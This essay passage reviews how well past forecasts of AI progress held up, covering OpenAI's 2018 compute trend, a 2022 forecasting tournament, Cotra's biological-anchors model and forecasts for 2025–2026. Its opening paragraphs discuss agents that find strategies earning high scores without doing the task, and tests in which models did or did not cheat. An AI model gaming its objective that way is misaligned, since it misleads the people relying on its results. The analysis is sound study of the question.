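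The argument about optimisers has the best record of the seven. For example, suppose one strategy in a million earns a high score without doing the task. An agent that tries a thousand strategies has about a 0.1% chance of finding such a strategy, while one that tries ten million is almost certain to. The argument doesn't depend on how the agent works, which is probably why it still held after the change from game-playing agents to language models.

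Finding a trick isn't the same as using it, though. One model in Vaid's tests never cheated, so "any" is too strong.

Expert intuition is the hardest of the seven kinds of reasoning to learn from because it has no steps to check. In 2023, Alexander judged the researchers' dates "just right" overall, but if the researchers were following something like Platt's law, the dates reflected how hard a task sounded.

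### OpenAI's compute trend

The most explicit argument of the period came in May 2018, when OpenAI's *AI and compute* reported that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Under Moore's law, taken here as a doubling every two years, it would have grown only sevenfold.

The figures came from counting arithmetic operations. AlexNet, the photograph-labelling network of 2012, trained for about five and a half days on two chips that could each do 1.58 trillion operations a second. OpenAI assumed that the chips were busy a third of the time:

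2 × 1.58 × 10¹² × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ operations

Counting the operations needed for each photograph gave almost the same answer. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from October 2017 that learned by self-play, was at the other end of the chart. Multiplying AlexNet's total by 300,000 gives about 1.5 × 10²³ operations.

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the main part of the analysis, argued that more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance" within many existing fields. It also gave reasons why growth in compute might continue. Companies were designing chips for AI, researchers had found ways to use more chips at once, and money wasn't yet a limit. The largest training runs used hardware that cost a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware.

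OpenAI wrote that nobody should be sure the growth would end soon, but it did not predict that the trend would last. It wrote that even a reasonable chance of rapid progress made it urgent to work on safety and misuse.

The growth slowed almost at once. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), a post on the forum LessWrong, counted less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the three years before. Such counts are rough, and estimates for DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar, in the post and its comments, ranged from 6 × 10²² to 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations. The highest estimate would have roughly matched the trend. The post's own figure was near the lower end and was based on DeepMind's published description of the final system.

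Growth in training compute then picked up again with language models. *Trends in AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts it at fivefold a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is about 12 doublings above AlphaGo Zero. Over the same period, Moore's law would have given four doublings, and OpenAI's 3.4-month rate would have given 27, producing a run about 50,000 times larger than Grok 4's.

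Training compute couldn't keep growing at the old rate because it would have become too expensive. Doubling every 3.4 months means growing 11.5-fold a year. If chips give 49% more performance per dollar each year, as they have recently, spending has to grow nearly eightfold a year. Starting from $5 million in 2018, a single training run would have needed $1 trillion of hardware by 2024. In *Interpreting AI compute trends* (July 2018), Carey called the growth "astoundingly fast" and asked what would happen if it continued.

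The current growth in training compute may also reach a limit. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, but expects that extending them beyond about nine months won't be worthwhile. Developers may reach that length around 2027, though they could compensate by using more chips.

OpenAI was right that compute would grow far faster than Moore's law and that much stronger systems would follow, but the growth rate it gave was badly wrong for the next seven years. Its chart also didn't help predict which capabilities would come first. The largest entry was AlphaGo Zero, a Go program. OpenAI listed "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, in an appendix of important results that had needed little compute. The transformer's training run used about a twenty-thousandth as much compute as AlphaGo Zero's.

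### The forecasting tournament of 2022

These lessons suggest extending trends while considering what could stop them, and distrusting a sense that something is too hard. One test of them is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts on various risks between June and October 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions.

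The superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred on three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the experts gave 24.6%. The olympiad was the biggest surprise. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%.

The superforecasters and experts overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. Moving every technology forecast earlier would have made these errors worse.

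Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple programs, one that extended the current trend and one that predicted no change. The second result weakens the support that the first gives to trend-following. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, for which predicting no change usually does well, but it would have done terribly on the AI benchmarks.

The median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that this estimate was already too low by 2023. Many participants had estimated the current cost and added a modest amount, without considering how fast it had been rising. Some participants forecasting chip prices used data so old that they unknowingly predicted future prices above current ones.

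The XPT forecasters' reasons for expecting slow progress included possible limits to scaling and the poor record of earlier AI forecasts. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* also reports the argument that we may live in a simulation where nobody can build human-level AI. The poor record of earlier forecasts was a fair point, but it is a reason for wider uncertainty in both directions.

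### One wrong number in a careful model

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy tried to estimate when AI would transform the world, using a model known as biological anchors. Its core is a division:

years to wait = log(compute needed ÷ compute available) ÷ log(growth per year)

Cotra estimated the compute needed from several comparisons with biology, such as the human brain and all of animal evolution. The growth rate combined spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress (getting the same result from fewer operations). The model gave a median date of around 2050.

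Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's inputs with later data. She was close on spending and chip prices, but she expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year when they actually improved by about 200%. Overall, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

Suppose transformative AI needs a trillion times more effective compute than was available in 2020. Reaching that level would take nearly 22 years if effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, and about 12 if it grew 10.7-fold. Correcting only the algorithmic figure shortens the 22 years to about 13, so it accounts for most of the difference. Cotra's full model was slower because it assumed that growth would slow over time. When John Crox put recent data into a 2023 successor to the model, the date moved to 2030.

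Cotra's figure came mainly from a study of how much compute it took to match AlexNet's accuracy. The amount had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of roughly 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimise for a system nobody has built. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra had said that this part of the model had received the least thought.

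The model therefore at least partly passes the test of having a bad number replaced. Its result agrees with what people now expect, but those expectations could be wrong, and we can't check them until 2030.

In the Astral Codex Ten comments, one reader suggested that social pressure had determined Cotra's answer in advance, and that she would have adjusted something else if she had used a better figure for algorithms. Her 2022 revision to 2040 had moved in the same direction as general opinion. The reply was that only one suitable study of algorithms existed in 2020, which left little room for adjustment. The reader answered that the revision had also changed about five other things. Nobody can settle this from the published model, and the same doubt applies to most forecasts that come with a calculation.

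### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI reviewed forecasts about 2025 from 421 people, many of them early in AI careers. The forecasters mostly did well where they could extend a benchmark's trend. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%.

Forecasters did worst on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, where they expected AI to score 62% and it reached 82%. Some of those who explained their forecasts had set the trend aside because the problems seemed hard, and others argued that laboratories would avoid reporting high scores because these might attract scrutiny. This reasoning led to the miss, though only a few dozen people explained their forecasts.

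Extrapolating from past trends led forecasters to underestimate revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Many had assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, as it had before, but it grew almost fivefold.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In August 2025 he had predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. Like the people who got the same benchmark almost exactly right for 2025, he had extended a trend. But progress had sped up in 2024, and he had assumed a rate halfway between the old one and the new one. The accuracy of a trend forecast therefore depends on which part of the trend the forecaster extends.

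He had also misread the scale. At the low end of a benchmark, steady progress tends to multiply the score by a constant factor, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

AI advanced in mathematics faster than nearly everyone expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium problems in September 2026. He had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a large gap between solving problems with known answers and coming up with new ideas. De Neufville made a similar assumption about forecasting. In 2025 he doubted that language models could compete with the best human forecasters, partly because the models seemed poor at new insights, but a year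 later he thought they were close to doing so (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

Forecasts about society have been less reliable. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, wrote a year-by-year story called "What 2026 Looks Like". According to the yearly counts in *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), 19 of the story's 35 claims about 2022–2024 were fully right, nine were partly right and seven were wrong. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds that most of the technical claims held up, including the size of the largest training run in 2024, but most of the political and cultural ones didn't. Kokotajlo expected a much larger surge of AI propaganda than the one that came, the same weakness as in the 2018 warnings about political fakes.

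### How far a small record can go

Fewer of these cases are independent than it seems. The 2022 tournament's four AI questions all went the same way, largely because language models improved quickly. Kokotajlo had probably read some of the same warnings about propaganda as everyone else, so his error isn't a separate test of those warnings.

With so few cases, some arguments will look good by chance. If all seven arguments in the table were worthless, and each had produced three independent forecasts with even odds of coming true, the chance that at least one would have a perfect record would be 1 − (7/8)⁷, or about 61%.

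The labels are also open to dispute, because someone chose them after seeing the results. Hinton's forecast could count as extending a demonstration or as an argument about costs. Sutskever's email of July 2017 mixed reasoning from compute, demonstrations and intuition. A fairer test would have people who don't know the outcomes sort the original texts, though such people would be hard to find now.

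How someone collects the forecasts matters as much. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest public predictions" and had marked one of its five settled forecasts as correct. The State of AI Report, which grades its own yearly forecasts, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its graders have a reason to be generous, but loud predictions are also likely to be unusually bold.

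Some hits were probably lucky. Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. Thousands of people were making predictions, so a few would have been right whatever their reasoning. Errors can also cancel out. Cotra's highest and lowest estimates of the compute needed roughly balanced, so the average was close to the most plausible estimate. Astral Codex Ten leaves open whether that was good design or luck.

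Finally, some forecasters were building what they forecast. Todd finds that the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18. They could see unreleased models and decide how much to spend on the next ones. OpenAI's 2018 analysis ended with an invitation to apply for jobs at the company, which later raised billions of dollars for compute. The growth in compute since then is partly a result of people acting on the analysis.

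Companies can affect whether a forecast can be scored. Participants in Epoch AI's review gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of the risk that its models could manipulate opinion. OpenAI dropped that category from its framework in April 2025, leaving the question unresolved.
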